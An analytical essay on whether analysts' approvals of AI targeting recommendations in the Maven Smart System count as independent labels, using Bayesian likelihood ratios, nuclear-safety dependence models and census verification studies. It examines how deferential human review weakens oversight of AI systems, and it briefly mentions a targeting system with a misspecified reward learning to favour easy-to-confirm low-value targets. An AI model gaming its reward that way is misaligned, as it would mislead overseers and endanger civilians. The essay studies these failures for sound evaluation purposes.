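# Whether analyst approvals of machine target recommendations count as independent labels

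## Recommendations, approvals and labels in targeting

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and matching a weapon to it. Much of the work is examining satellite pictures, drone video, radar returns and intercepted signals, and there is more of this material than any staff can get through. Armed forces now use machine-learning software for the first pass. The software picks out an object, place or person and proposes it as a target of a given kind, such as a missile launcher at certain coordinates. This proposal is a recommendation. An analyst looks at it and accepts or rejects it, and a recorded acceptance is an approval.

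If trained analysts accepted 95 of every 100 recommendations, how they reached those decisions determines whether a programme manager can conclude that the software is right about 95% of the time, or give the approvals to developers as examples of correct answers. An analyst who looked at a box marked "launcher", saw nothing obviously wrong and clicked has added much less information than one who worked out afresh that the object was a launcher. The two approvals look identical in the record. High agreement can result from accurate software, deferential reviewers or a mixture of both, and the agreement rate alone cannot show which.

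### One recommendation, from sensor to record

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon initiative founded in 2017, and the data company Palantir is its lead software integrator. At US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

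Suppose a satellite photographs a stretch of desert with one vehicle in it. A computer-vision model, software that finds and classifies objects in images, processes the picture. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from imagery and maps, has built such models for Maven. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told The Cipher Brief that the object to identify typically fills about 0.02 percent of the field of view. If the model finds a match, it outputs a detection, which consists of a location in the image, a class such as "launcher", and usually a confidence score. The score measures how strongly the pixels fit what the model learned about that class. A score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such detections are right unless somebody has checked the scores against known cases.

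The detection then reaches an analyst's screen, where, according to CSIS, a yellow box marks the potential target. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a fuller, hypothetical display that ranks targets and gives a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians for each. In both cases, the system's answer is already on the screen when the analyst first looks. The analyst then accepts or rejects a suggested identification, such as a launcher, instead of working out what is there.

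Later reviewers start from a target that the software has proposed and an analyst has already accepted. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises, describes a digital workflow that runs from intelligence analysts to the decision-makers who choose targets, then to firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. Staff narrow the candidates to lawful targets, rank them and send a strike request up the chain of command. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's illustration, a commander and a military lawyer weigh the expected harm to civilians at this stage. A Maven user can compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack from the same screen and watch the result.

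Probasco reports that Maven can store battle damage assessments. She left operational detail out of her study because the system was in use, and neither she nor CSIS explains how Maven stores an analyst's approval or rejection, or whether it logs what the screen showed when the analyst decided. Whether it logs the screen matters a good deal to anyone who later wants to use approvals as evidence.

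The 2026 war on Iran placed heavy demand on this workflow. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, and CSIS credits Maven with helping to make the first day's pace possible. These strike counts do not measure how many targets began as machine detections, how many recommendations analysts rejected, or how much of the list planners had prepared before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes at the start of a study of such systems. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators have an "exceedingly small" window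 in which to review a target.

Both men may be right. Probasco reports that the Army's stated goal is a thousand good decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If a cell of twenty people, the size the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, shared that load evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The press has reported shorter times, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, judge that early reports of Israeli officers spending seconds on each output of a system called Lavender were likely incorrect.

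### What people do with an approval

The commander first uses the approval as grounds for a strike, since it means that a qualified person has looked at the recommendation and accepts it.

An analyst's approval can also be used to score the model. Anyone who wants to know how often a model is right needs labels to check it against. A label is a recorded answer, target or not, that developers use to test or train a model. An annotator who marks a vehicle in an old satellite image as "launcher" has made one. NGA has set up a pilot scheme to accredit models, which Whitworth said should hold everyone to the same standards on matters such as accuracy, precision and location error (GovCIO Media, *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*). Each of those measures compares a model's output with a reference answer, and using an approval as that answer takes little extra work because the analyst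 has already produced it in ordinary work.

Finally, an approval can become training data. People label raw images, and the model learns from the labels (Defense One, 2024). If the labels are approvals, the model learns to produce whatever analysts approve. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a related problem, in which a system whose reward slightly misses its purpose could learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm.

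A label can be wrong, so it needs to be kept apart from ground truth, which is what the object, place or person really was. If the vehicle was a water tanker, then "water tanker" is the ground truth even if every analyst wrote "launcher". Experts' labels can also be wrong. During Google's early work on Maven, the company's engineer Reza Ghanadan reported several cases in which the model, with confidence above 90%, detected vehicles that expert labellers had missed (quoted by Harvard D3). Scoring the model against those labels would have counted these correct detections as errors. A file of approvals is also incomplete, because it contains nothing about launchers that the model failed to flag.

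An analyst's approval can be valid as part of an authorisation and still be a poor label. An authorisation's validity depends on who gave it, under what authority, by what procedure and on what information, while a label has to identify the object correctly. Suppose the rules require an analyst to examine the current image and one other source. She does so, finds that both are consistent with a launcher, and approves the recommendation. The commander orders the strike, and the vehicle turns out to have been a tanker. An inquiry might find that everyone acted properly, but the label "launcher" is still wrong, and a developer who trains a model on it teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

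A computer-vision model classifies only whether a patch of the image shows a launcher, while an analyst's approval may cover several questions, including whether the launcher belongs to the enemy and whether it is worth pursuing. Rejections are even harder to interpret. The analyst may have seen a tanker, a real launcher parked beside a clinic, or a launcher that a colleague had already put on the list. If the last two rejections were stored as "not a target" and passed to developers as "not a launcher", they would train the model to overlook launchers. Analysts may also change their threshold with the stakes, accepting a doubtful detection when the next step is another drone pass and rejecting the same detection when the next step is a bomb.

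If an analyst would have accepted a box whatever it contained, her approval of one around a real launcher is correct but gives the developer no information about the model. Kahn (2025) makes a similar point about safety in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, arguing that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk of using it.

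### Whether approvals flow back into military models

*Detections feedback in Vision Events*, documentation from the computer-vision company Roboflow, describes a dashboard where an operator marks each of a model's detections as correct, incorrect or inconclusive. Roboflow calls the result a record of where the model "agreed with the ground truth", but the marks only record whether an operator agreed with the model while looking at its answer. Customers can use the incorrect and inconclusive cases for retraining. A customer who selects only those cases would leave out the errors that operators had marked correct.

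There is less public evidence about military models. CSIS reports that Maven's interface lets users validate labels that other Maven models produce, and that analysts remain responsible for validating them. The objectives in NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* include better conversion of analysts' structured observations (entries in a standard format) into labels, more analyst feedback to models, and a common platform to manage labels, models and detections. NGA also credits Maven with millions of data labels, but does not specify how many came from people labeling an unmarked image and how many from people checking a machine's output.

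Developers do get looser feedback from users. Probasco describes 90-day cycles of development and testing in which soldiers worked alongside engineers. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and developers improved it. In other cases, operators switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. This is encouraging because these users did not simply accept what the algorithms produced. But reporting that an algorithm performs poorly in bad weather is different from adding several thousand approvals to a training set.

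NGA also buys labels. Breaking Defense's *NGA seeks help training AI to translate imagery for targeting intel* reported that one labelling contract, Sequoia, has a ceiling of $708 million over at most seven years. Commissioned labels can avoid the problem with approvals if the annotators do not start from a model's suggestions. NGA's objectives make it plausible that approvals of Maven's recommendations are turned into training labels, but none of these sources documents a pipeline that does this.

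### Independence, and two ways to lose it

What a tester wants from a label is that its errors have nothing to do with the model's errors. The statistical name for this is conditional independence. Write *T* for the ground truth, *M* for the model's answer and *A* for the analyst's. The two answers are conditionally independent when

P(*A* | *M*, *T*) = P(*A* | *T*),

that is, when, once the truth is known, the model's answer gives no further help in predicting the analyst's. An example: analysts who mistake 10 in every 100 water tankers for launchers also mistake 10 in every 100 of the tankers that the model has mistaken for launchers. A label that meets this condition is an independent label.

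The phrase "once the truth is known" matters because two competent judges will often agree, simply since both are usually right. Agreement is a problem when both are wrong. If the model wrongly flags 100 tankers, analysts whose errors are independent of the model's would approve 10 of them and catch 90. If they approve 60 instead, their errors are correlated with the model's, and a tester who relied on their approvals would record 60 of the model's 100 mistakes as successes.

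An analyst's label can lose its independence if the analyst sees the machine's answer first. In dependent verification, the analyst opens the image with the yellow box and the word "launcher" already on it and decides whether the box is right. In blind verification, a second analyst receives the same image without the box and writes down what is there, and the two answers are then compared. Dependent verification exposes the analyst to anchoring, which is being influenced by an answer seen first, and to automation bias, which is relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. It is also far quicker, which is much of the reason for having the software, because searching a whole satellite image for something that fills 0.02% of it is slow. A compromise would be to show the analyst where to look but hide the class and the score, although the location is itself a hint that something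 is there.

An analyst's label may not be independent of the model's even when neither has access to the other's answer. Suppose the model classifies a building as a barracks partly because a ten-year-old database entry lists it as one. An analyst who has never seen the recommendation looks up the building, finds the same entry and writes "barracks". If the entry is out of date, both labels are wrong because of the same record. O'Connor lists outdated intelligence among the reported causes of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Similarly, a camouflage net that causes the model's image classifier to miss a target may cause an analyst to miss it in the same photograph for the same reason.

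Hiding the recommendation keeps it from influencing the analyst, who may still rely on the same evidence as the model. Adding a new source of evidence addresses that second problem but does little if the analyst has already accepted the model's label. Whitworth, in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), said that "you're always looking for some corroboration" before claiming a positive identification. Corroboration is most useful when it comes from evidence that the model did not use. On a platform that already combines well over a hundred data sources, an analyst looking for a second source may well pick one that helped produce the recommendation.

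## How much an approval changes the odds that the target is real

An analyst who approves a recommendation after seeing it has not produced an independent label, but her approval may still carry some information about the target. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the probability that the target is real after she approves it. The calculation requires knowing how often the software's recommendations are right, how often the analyst approves a right one, and how often she approves a wrong one. The last figure matters most, and it can't be calculated from a file of approvals alone.

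### The likelihood ratio

Suppose the software flags vehicles as launchers, and 80% of the vehicles it flags are launchers. Before an analyst reviews a flagged vehicle, the odds that it is a launcher are 0.8 to 0.2, or four to one. These odds already reflect all the evidence from the recommendation, so the analyst's approval changes them only to the extent that it adds new evidence.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a recommendation is right once the analyst has approved it:

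P(right | approve) = P(approve | right) × P(right) / P(approve).

The chance that it is wrong has the same form, with "wrong" in place of "right". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(approve), which appears in both, and leaves

P(right | approve) / P(wrong | approve) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(approve | right) / P(approve | wrong)].

The odds that the target is real after an approval equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an approval is when the recommendation is right than when it is wrong. An analyst who approves 90% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If the odds were 4 to 1 before her approval, they are 18 to 1 after it, which is a probability of 18/19, or 94.7%.

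A stricter colleague who approves 45% of right recommendations and 10% of wrong ones also has a ratio of 4.5. A target he approves is as likely to be real as one she approves, although he approves recommendations half as often. If an analyst approves 90% of right recommendations and 90% of wrong ones, her ratio is 1, and her approval leaves the odds at four to one however experienced she is.

### What deference does to the ratio

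So far the analyst has judged every recommendation on its merits. Now suppose she accepts whatever is on the screen in a share *d* of her reviews (the deference rate), perhaps because she is tired or short of time, or because the software has been right all week. In the remaining reviews she judges for herself, approving a share *s* of correct recommendations (her hit rate) and a share *f* of wrong ones (her false-approval rate).

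A right recommendation can then win her approval through deference, with probability *d*, or through judgement, with probability (1 − *d*)*s*. For a wrong recommendation, *f* takes the place of *s*. The likelihood ratio becomes

(*d* + (1 − *d*)*s*) / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

Only the deference rate varies in the table. The software is right 80% of the time throughout, with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2. These values are illustrative, since only experiments can show how often real reviewers approve wrong answers.

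| Deference rate *d* | Share of right recommendations approved | Share of wrong recommendations approved | Likelihood ratio | Agreement rate | Chance that an approved target is real | Information per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% | 4.50 | 76% | 94.7% | 0.275 bits |
| 0.5 | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 88% | 86.4% | 0.106 bits |
| 0.9 | 99% | 92% | 1.08 | 97.6% | 81.1% | 0.018 bits |
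| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 80% | 0 bits |

As the analyst defers more to the software, she approves more of its recommendations, and each approval is weaker evidence that the target is real. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. With no deference, she approves 720 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. At a deference rate of 0.9, she approves 792 of the right ones and 184 of the wrong ones, which adds 72 launchers and 144 vehicles that are something else.

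Deference mostly changes the bottom of the fraction. It can raise the analyst's approval of right recommendations only from 90% to 100%, but it can raise her approval of wrong ones from 20% to 100%. However skilled she is, the ratio can never exceed 1/*d*, because the top of the fraction is never more than 1 and the bottom is never less than *d*. If an analyst never makes a mistake when she judges for herself but defers half the time, her approval has a ratio of 2 and raises the chance that the target is real from 80% to 88.9%. The fallible analyst in the table does better than that when she never defers. At a deference rate of 0.9, replacing the analyst in the table with the flawless one would raise the figure only from 81.1% to 81.6%, so a programme with that rate would gain almost nothing from better training in image recognition.

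The agreement rate is a poor guide to whether approved targets are real. A rate of 88% could come from software that is right 80% of the time and an analyst who defers in half her reviews, as in the table, in which case 86% of approved targets are real. It could also come from software that is right 97% of the time and an analyst with the same *s* and *f* who never defers, in which case 99% are real. Deference can also hide a decline in the software. If an enemy starts to use decoys and the share of right recommendations drops from 80% to 50%, the agreement rate of an analyst who never defers falls from 76% to 55%, and somebody will probably ask why. For an analyst who defers in 90% of her reviews, it falls only from 97.6% to 95.5%.

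Scoring the analysts against the truth would help, but less than one might expect. If a correct decision means approving a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, the analyst in the table scores 88% with no deference and 80.8% at a deference rate of 0.9. An analyst who approves everything without looking at the pictures scores 80%, because that is the software's accuracy.

### Information gained per review

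The chance that an approved target is real describes only the approvals. Mutual information takes in rejections as well, and measures how much one review reduces uncertainty about the target on average. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability *p*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

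Entropy is zero when the answer is certain and reaches 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely. Let *T* be the truth about the target and *A* the analyst's answer. Among items that the software has recommended, the mutual information between *T* and *A* is the entropy before the review minus the average entropy after it:

H(*T*) − [P(approve) × H(*T* | approve) + P(reject) × H(*T* | reject)].

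The calculation is restricted to recommended items because including the others would make an analyst who only copies the software look highly informative. If she copied its answer on every vehicle in the desert, flagged or not, her answers would usually be right because the software usually is. But her approval of a vehicle the software had already recommended would add no information about whether the target is real.

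For the analyst who never defers, the entropy before review is H(0.8) = 0.7219 bits. She approves 76% of recommendations, and an approved target is real with probability 0.947, which has an entropy of 0.2975. She rejects the other 24%, and a rejected target is real with probability one third, which has an entropy of 0.9183. The average afterwards is 0.76 × 0.2975 + 0.24 × 0.9183 = 0.4465, and the gain is 0.7219 − 0.4465 = 0.2754 bits. (A rejection on its own leaves the reader less certain than before, since one third is nearer to an even chance than four fifths. Over all reviews the average uncertainty still falls.)

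The same calculation gives 0.106 bits at a deference rate of 0.5 and 0.018 bits at 0.9. By this measure, an analyst who defers nine times in ten has to review about fifteen targets to provide as much information as a colleague who never defers provides by reviewing one. A log that counts completed reviews would not show this difference, because it would count each of her reviews the same as each of her colleague's.

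### Why a rejection keeps its force

Deference damages approvals and leaves rejections alone. To reject a recommendation, the analyst has to be judging for herself, so the chance that she rejects a right one is (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) and the chance that she rejects a wrong one is (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*). The likelihood ratio for a rejection is

(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)) = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*).

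The deference rate cancels out of the ratio for a rejection. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, that ratio is 0.1/0.8, or 1/8, which lowers the odds that the target is real from 4:1 to 1:2. A rejected target therefore has a 33% chance of being real, whether the analyst never defers or defers nine times in ten.

Deference reduces how often she rejects a recommendation. In 1,000 reviews she rejects 240 with no deference, 120 at a deference rate of 0.5 and 24 at a rate of 0.9. Two thirds of the rejections are correct at each rate, so the number of the software's mistakes that she catches falls from 160 to 80 to 16. On these assumptions, one rejection after forty approvals is more informative than any of the approvals, though a supervisor may be tempted to treat it as a slip. The ratio of 1/8 applies only to rejections that mean "this is not a launcher".

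The asymmetry reverses for an analyst who distrusts the software. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated aid's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. If an analyst rejects half of all recommendations regardless of what they show and judges the rest as before, her approvals keep their ratio of 4.5. Her rejections become weak evidence, and a target she rejects still has a 71% chance of being real.

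### When deference varies from case to case

An analyst may well defer more on some recommendations than on others, which a single deference rate doesn't capture. Approvals from two analysts with the same average rate can then be very different evidence that a target is real.

Suppose she tends to defer when the picture is unclear, and the software makes most of its mistakes on unclear pictures. She might defer on 40% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. Her overall deference rate is still 0.5 (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9), but she now approves 94% of right recommendations and 92% of wrong ones, for a ratio of 1.02. An approved target is then real 80.3% of the time instead of 86.4%. Her rejections also become much less informative. She rejects 6% of right recommendations and 8% of wrong ones, so a rejected target still has a 75% chance of being real. The result that rejections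 stay informative despite deference assumes that deference is unrelated to whether the software is right.

Showing the analyst a confidence score can have the opposite effect. If high scores mostly accompany right answers, an analyst who defers to high scores will defer more often when the software is right. Say she defers on 57.5% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, which is again an overall rate of 0.5. The ratio rises to 2.66, and an approved target is real 91.4% of the time. But part of that improvement comes from the score. Anyone with the scores on file already knows that high-scoring recommendations are more reliable, and among recommendations with the same score, the approval adds less. If wrong recommendations often get high scores, deferring to the score does the same damage as deferring on unclear pictures.

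The formula also assumes that in each review the analyst either accepts the recommendation without checking it or judges the image as if she had not seen the recommendation. She could instead examine the image properly but still lean towards the recommendation. The recommendation would then change *s* and *f* themselves, so values measured on unmarked images would no longer apply.

### The same formula in nuclear safety

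Engineers who assess nuclear power plants face a version of this problem. If one worker opens the wrong valve and another checks the work, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate error rates only if the failures are independent. Swain and Guttmann's Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) corrects for dependence between the failures. They published it in 1983 in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, a Sandia National Laboratories manual for estimating how often plant staff will make mistakes.

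THERP has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the chance that a second task fails given that the first has failed. At low dependence, for example, the chance is (1 + 19*k*)/20, where *k* is the second task's failure rate when the tasks are independent. This equals *d* + (1 − *d*)*k* with *d* = 1/20. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that the same expression covers all five levels, with a different *d* for each. If the first failure is a wrong recommendation and the second is the analyst's approval of it, *k* is her false-approval rate *f*, and the THERP equation gives the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

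| THERP level | *d* | Chance that the second task fails after the first has failed | If *k* = 0.2 | If *k* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | 20% | 0.1% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 24% | 5.1% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 31.4% | 14.4% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*)/2 | 60% | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

With *k* = 0.2, the analyst approves 60% of wrong recommendations at high dependence, the same share as at a deference rate of 0.5. The last column is for a very good checker, who would miss one error in a thousand when working independently. At low dependence, that checker misses about one in twenty, some fifty times as many.

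The levels look more precise than they are. According to Yang and Park, the values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, yet practitioners have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The two researchers tried to estimate *d* from experiments by turning the formula round:

*d* = (observed failure rate after a first failure − *k*) / (1 − *k*).

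Their data came from students starting up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, the estimates ran from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the researchers could not measure *k*, so they borrowed a value of 0.001 from another method. A student who is weak at everything also tends to fail both tasks, which raises the estimate even if neither failure influenced the other. These results make a fixed 5% for "low dependence" hard to defend, but they are too uncertain to supply a replacement value.

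Practitioners' guidance on what raises or lowers dependence is more useful for targeting. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) discusses SPAR-H, a simplified method that borrows THERP's dependence levels. SPAR-H's rule for second checkers requires dependence to be at least moderate for the third error in a sequence and at least high for the fourth. Whaley and Kelly restrict this rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder. They consider dependence likely if the two people know and trust each other and the check does not use a form. An analyst shown a yellow box labeled "launcher" is in much the same position as that checker, with software in the operator's place.

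In THERP, which deals with small steps such as pressing buttons and turning switches, the assessor presumes dependence and has to justify any claim of independence. Whaley and Kelly argue that this presumption should be reversed in SPAR-H, which deals with larger events made up of many steps. Approving a recommendation is a single short step that follows directly from the one before it, so THERP's presumption seems to fit better.

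According to Whaley and Kelly, a change of crew or a long delay does not guarantee independence, because a whole organisation can share a mistaken picture of events. New information can restore independence if it is strong enough to change that picture. They give the example of a reactor that was shut down when a relief valve stuck open and the coolant level dropped by about 15 inches. The operators noticed and stopped the leak within 17 minutes. A risk assessment then had to consider whether, if they had missed the leak, they would also have failed to inject water in the 70 minutes left before core damage. Whaley and Kelly set the dependence between these two failures at zero, because by then the pumps would have been failing and alarms sounding, and the crew could hardly have kept believing that all was well. In targeting, a new drone pass that shows the supposed launcher pumping water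 would provide this kind of information. A second analyst who looks at the same boxed image receives no new information.

### Whether a follower's agreement is evidence

Philosophers have argued over the same likelihood ratio in cases where experts disagree. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between two disagreeing experts, and whether it helps to count the other experts on each side. His first reason for doubt is the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe him.

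Goldman proves this with the ratio. Let *X* be the first expert's belief that a claim is true and *Y* the second expert's belief that it is true. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is

[P(*X* | true) / P(*X* | false)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, true) / P(*Y* | *X*, false)].

The first fraction measures the evidence from *X* alone, and the second measures what *Y* adds to it. If *X* is the targeting software and *Y* is the analyst, the second fraction is the likelihood ratio of an approval. A blind follower always agrees with *X*, so the fraction is 1/1 and *Y* adds nothing. Goldman extends the result to followers who sometimes disagree with *X*. If *Y* agrees with *X* 80% of the time when the claim is true and 80% when it is false, the fraction is still 1. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of *X*.

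In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett describes a student in a logic exam who rolls a die and copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He will probably score well if his neighbour is good, but anyone who has seen the neighbour's paper learns nothing more from his. An analyst who rejected one recommendation in six at random would be in the same position. Her 83% agreement rate would look like the work of a careful reviewer, but neither her approvals nor her rejections would be evidence about whether a target is real.

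Goldman holds that *Y*'s agreement counts only if *Y* is more likely to agree with *X* when the claim is true than when it is false. The analyst in the deference formula meets this condition whenever *s* is greater than *f* and *d* is less than 1, though only barely at a deference rate of 0.9. Goldman explicitly allows *Y* to start from *X*'s view. *Y* might listen to *X*'s reasons, look for objections that *X* never considered, find that they fail, and only then agree. By his argument, an analyst's approval can therefore count even when she sees the software's recommendation, but its value depends on her ability to refuse when the software is wrong.

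Two philosophers think this concedes too little to followers. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady rejects what he calls Goldman's "non-independence principle" and says the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain his alternative with weather forecasts in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be poor at predicting the weather and still be good at telling which meteorologists to trust. Their agreement is then evidence that this meteorologist is reliable, even if they would have repeated any forecast she made.

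In a 2013 paper that Barnett reconstructs, Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two ways of depending on a source. A person depends autonomously if she assesses the source's reliability, watches for signs of error and compares the answer with what she already knows. Lackey accepts that a non-autonomous follower, who repeats the source uncritically, adds no support. But she argues that an autonomous follower can add support even if her belief rests entirely on the source.

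Barnett replies that Lackey's category covers two different activities, one of which is checking the answer. If a student who copies has a 50% chance of finding and correcting each mistake, his agreement is evidence, because he might have disagreed. If he also never changes a right answer, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.5, or 2. This is partial independence, which Goldman's condition already covers.

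The other activity is checking the source. Suppose the student has satisfied himself that his neighbour is good at logic and then copies her answers without looking at the problem. His favourable opinion of her is evidence for her answers, but Barnett points out that the copying adds no further evidence. His opinion would have been equally good evidence if he had fallen ill and missed the exam.

Barnett's reply also shows where Coady's point fits in the targeting calculation. An analyst who has worked with the software for months and now accepts its recommendations with little scrutiny may have good grounds for trusting it. Her trust is evidence about how often the software is right, which is the 80% at the start of the calculation. It does not raise the likelihood ratio of each approval, and it counts only once, however many recommendations she accepts. If testers have already measured the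 software's accuracy against sound labels, her trust adds little. It could matter a good deal if nobody has run such a test, for instance when the software is used in a new region and only the analysts there have seen how it performs. Even then, a programme manager would learn more by asking those analysts how often the software has been wrong than by counting their approvals.

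## Why reviewers miss errors in answers they have already seen

An approval's value as evidence depends mostly on how often the reviewer approves a wrong answer, and that rate can be learned only by observation. Statistical agencies were measuring it long before targeting software existed, because a census relies on clerks who convert written answers into code numbers and on other clerks who check the codes.

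### Checking codes in official statistics

Someone writes "brain surgeon" on a census form, and a coder enters the number for that occupation. A second clerk then checks the code, either by looking at it (dependent verification) or by coding the answer again without seeing the first code (independent, or blind, verification).

Sweden's statistical office largely took dependent verification for granted when it planned its 1965 census. It tested the method two years later, as Lyberg recounts in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (1986). Three especially skilled coders worked separately through a sample of forms that verifiers had already checked, and the researchers treated a code as correct if at least two of the three agreed on it. In one subsample, the original coders had made 19 errors in 1,147 cases on a simple item, each person's relationship to the head of the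 household, and nine remained after verification. For industry, a three-digit code that takes much more judgement, they had made 80 errors in 548 cases, and 53 remained.

Verification removed 53% of the errors on the easy item and 34% on the hard one. Across the census, it cost more than a fifth as much as the coding itself. The verifiers plainly missed a great many errors, although Lyberg thought the percentages probably understated how well they did, because the majority of three experts could also be wrong on hard items.

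*An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (Harris, 1984) summarised studies that found the same thing at the US Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics, which compiles US figures on health and causes of death. Verifiers who could see the first coder's work tended to agree with it. In some cases they accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes, though they almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. A verifier's objection therefore meant the code was almost certainly wrong, but her acceptance was only weak evidence that it was right. If she accepted every right code and 70% of the wrong ones, she was only about 1.4 times as likely to accept a right code as a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 1.4).

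Harris also shows how missed errors distort quality control. Suppose 14% of the codes in a batch are wrong, and the agency accepts the batch if verifiers find no more than seven errors in a sample of 90. If the verifiers catch every error, the batch has about a 5% chance of passing. If they miss half, the chance rises to 71%. The agency would then believe its coding was accurate because its verifiers found few errors.

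Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report later experiments in which control coders missed at least half of the errors. Field workers checking lists of homes also overlooked omissions, adding only 81% of the homes missing from the list they started with.

Harris notes an exception for items that need no judgement, such as sex, age and place of birth, where dependent verification works better. A verifier who sees "female" beside the code for "male" can easily spot the mismatch. Coding a cause of death takes extensive training, and independent checks of that coding are much more accurate. Targeting involves both kinds of checking. Comparing the coordinates on a strike request with those of the detection resembles checking the code for sex, while deciding whether the yellow box contains a launcher is closer to coding a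 cause of death.

By 1986 Statistics Sweden had largely switched to independent verification, although it cost more, took longer and disrupted the work. Independent coders also make mistakes, but their agreement is strong evidence that a code is right. In an NCHS study of cause-of-death coding, codes that three coders had each chosen independently were right 98.5% of the time, compared with slightly less than 80% for codes that only two of the three had chosen.

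### Anchoring and automation bias

Part of the explanation for the missed errors is anchoring. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that a value people have already seen pulls their next estimate towards it, even when the value is irrelevant. Software's suggestions are usually relevant, which gives people a better reason to move. Researchers can measure the pull by asking for an estimate before and after the person sees the suggestion. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight of advice is

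(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, she has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the prediction and 1 if she had adopted it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts each judge 20 images unaided, then judge them again two weeks later with a prediction from working software. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the prediction had nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate, and its weight rose under time pressure. The experts' accuracy improved overall.

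Moving towards the software's estimate was often sensible. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving half the weight to well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational. But using the expert's final estimate to check the software can make the software look more accurate than it is. Suppose the true figure is 30%, the expert's own estimate is also 30% and the software's is 50%. If she splits the difference, she records 40%, and the software appears to be wrong by 10 percentage points when it is wrong by 20.

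Anchoring can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it and the true value fell on the same side of a 25% threshold used in DNA testing. In about 7% of the aided readings, an expert who had been right without aid gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong prediction. This is a share of all aided readings, including those with a correct prediction, so it understates how often a wrong prediction misled an expert who had been right. Some of the changes might have happened without the prediction, which can't be checked because the experts did not do a second unaided reading. Lyberg mentions cases in which coders who received the same material twice changed more than 10% of their own codes.

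Anchoring can mislead an analyst even when she examines a picture carefully. Automation bias also covers the reviewer who examines it less carefully because the software has already produced an answer. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, who defined automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The psychologists distinguished two kinds of error. An analyst makes an error of omission if she overlooks a launcher because the software did not flag it, and an error of commission if she approves a tanker as a launcher because the software labelled it one.

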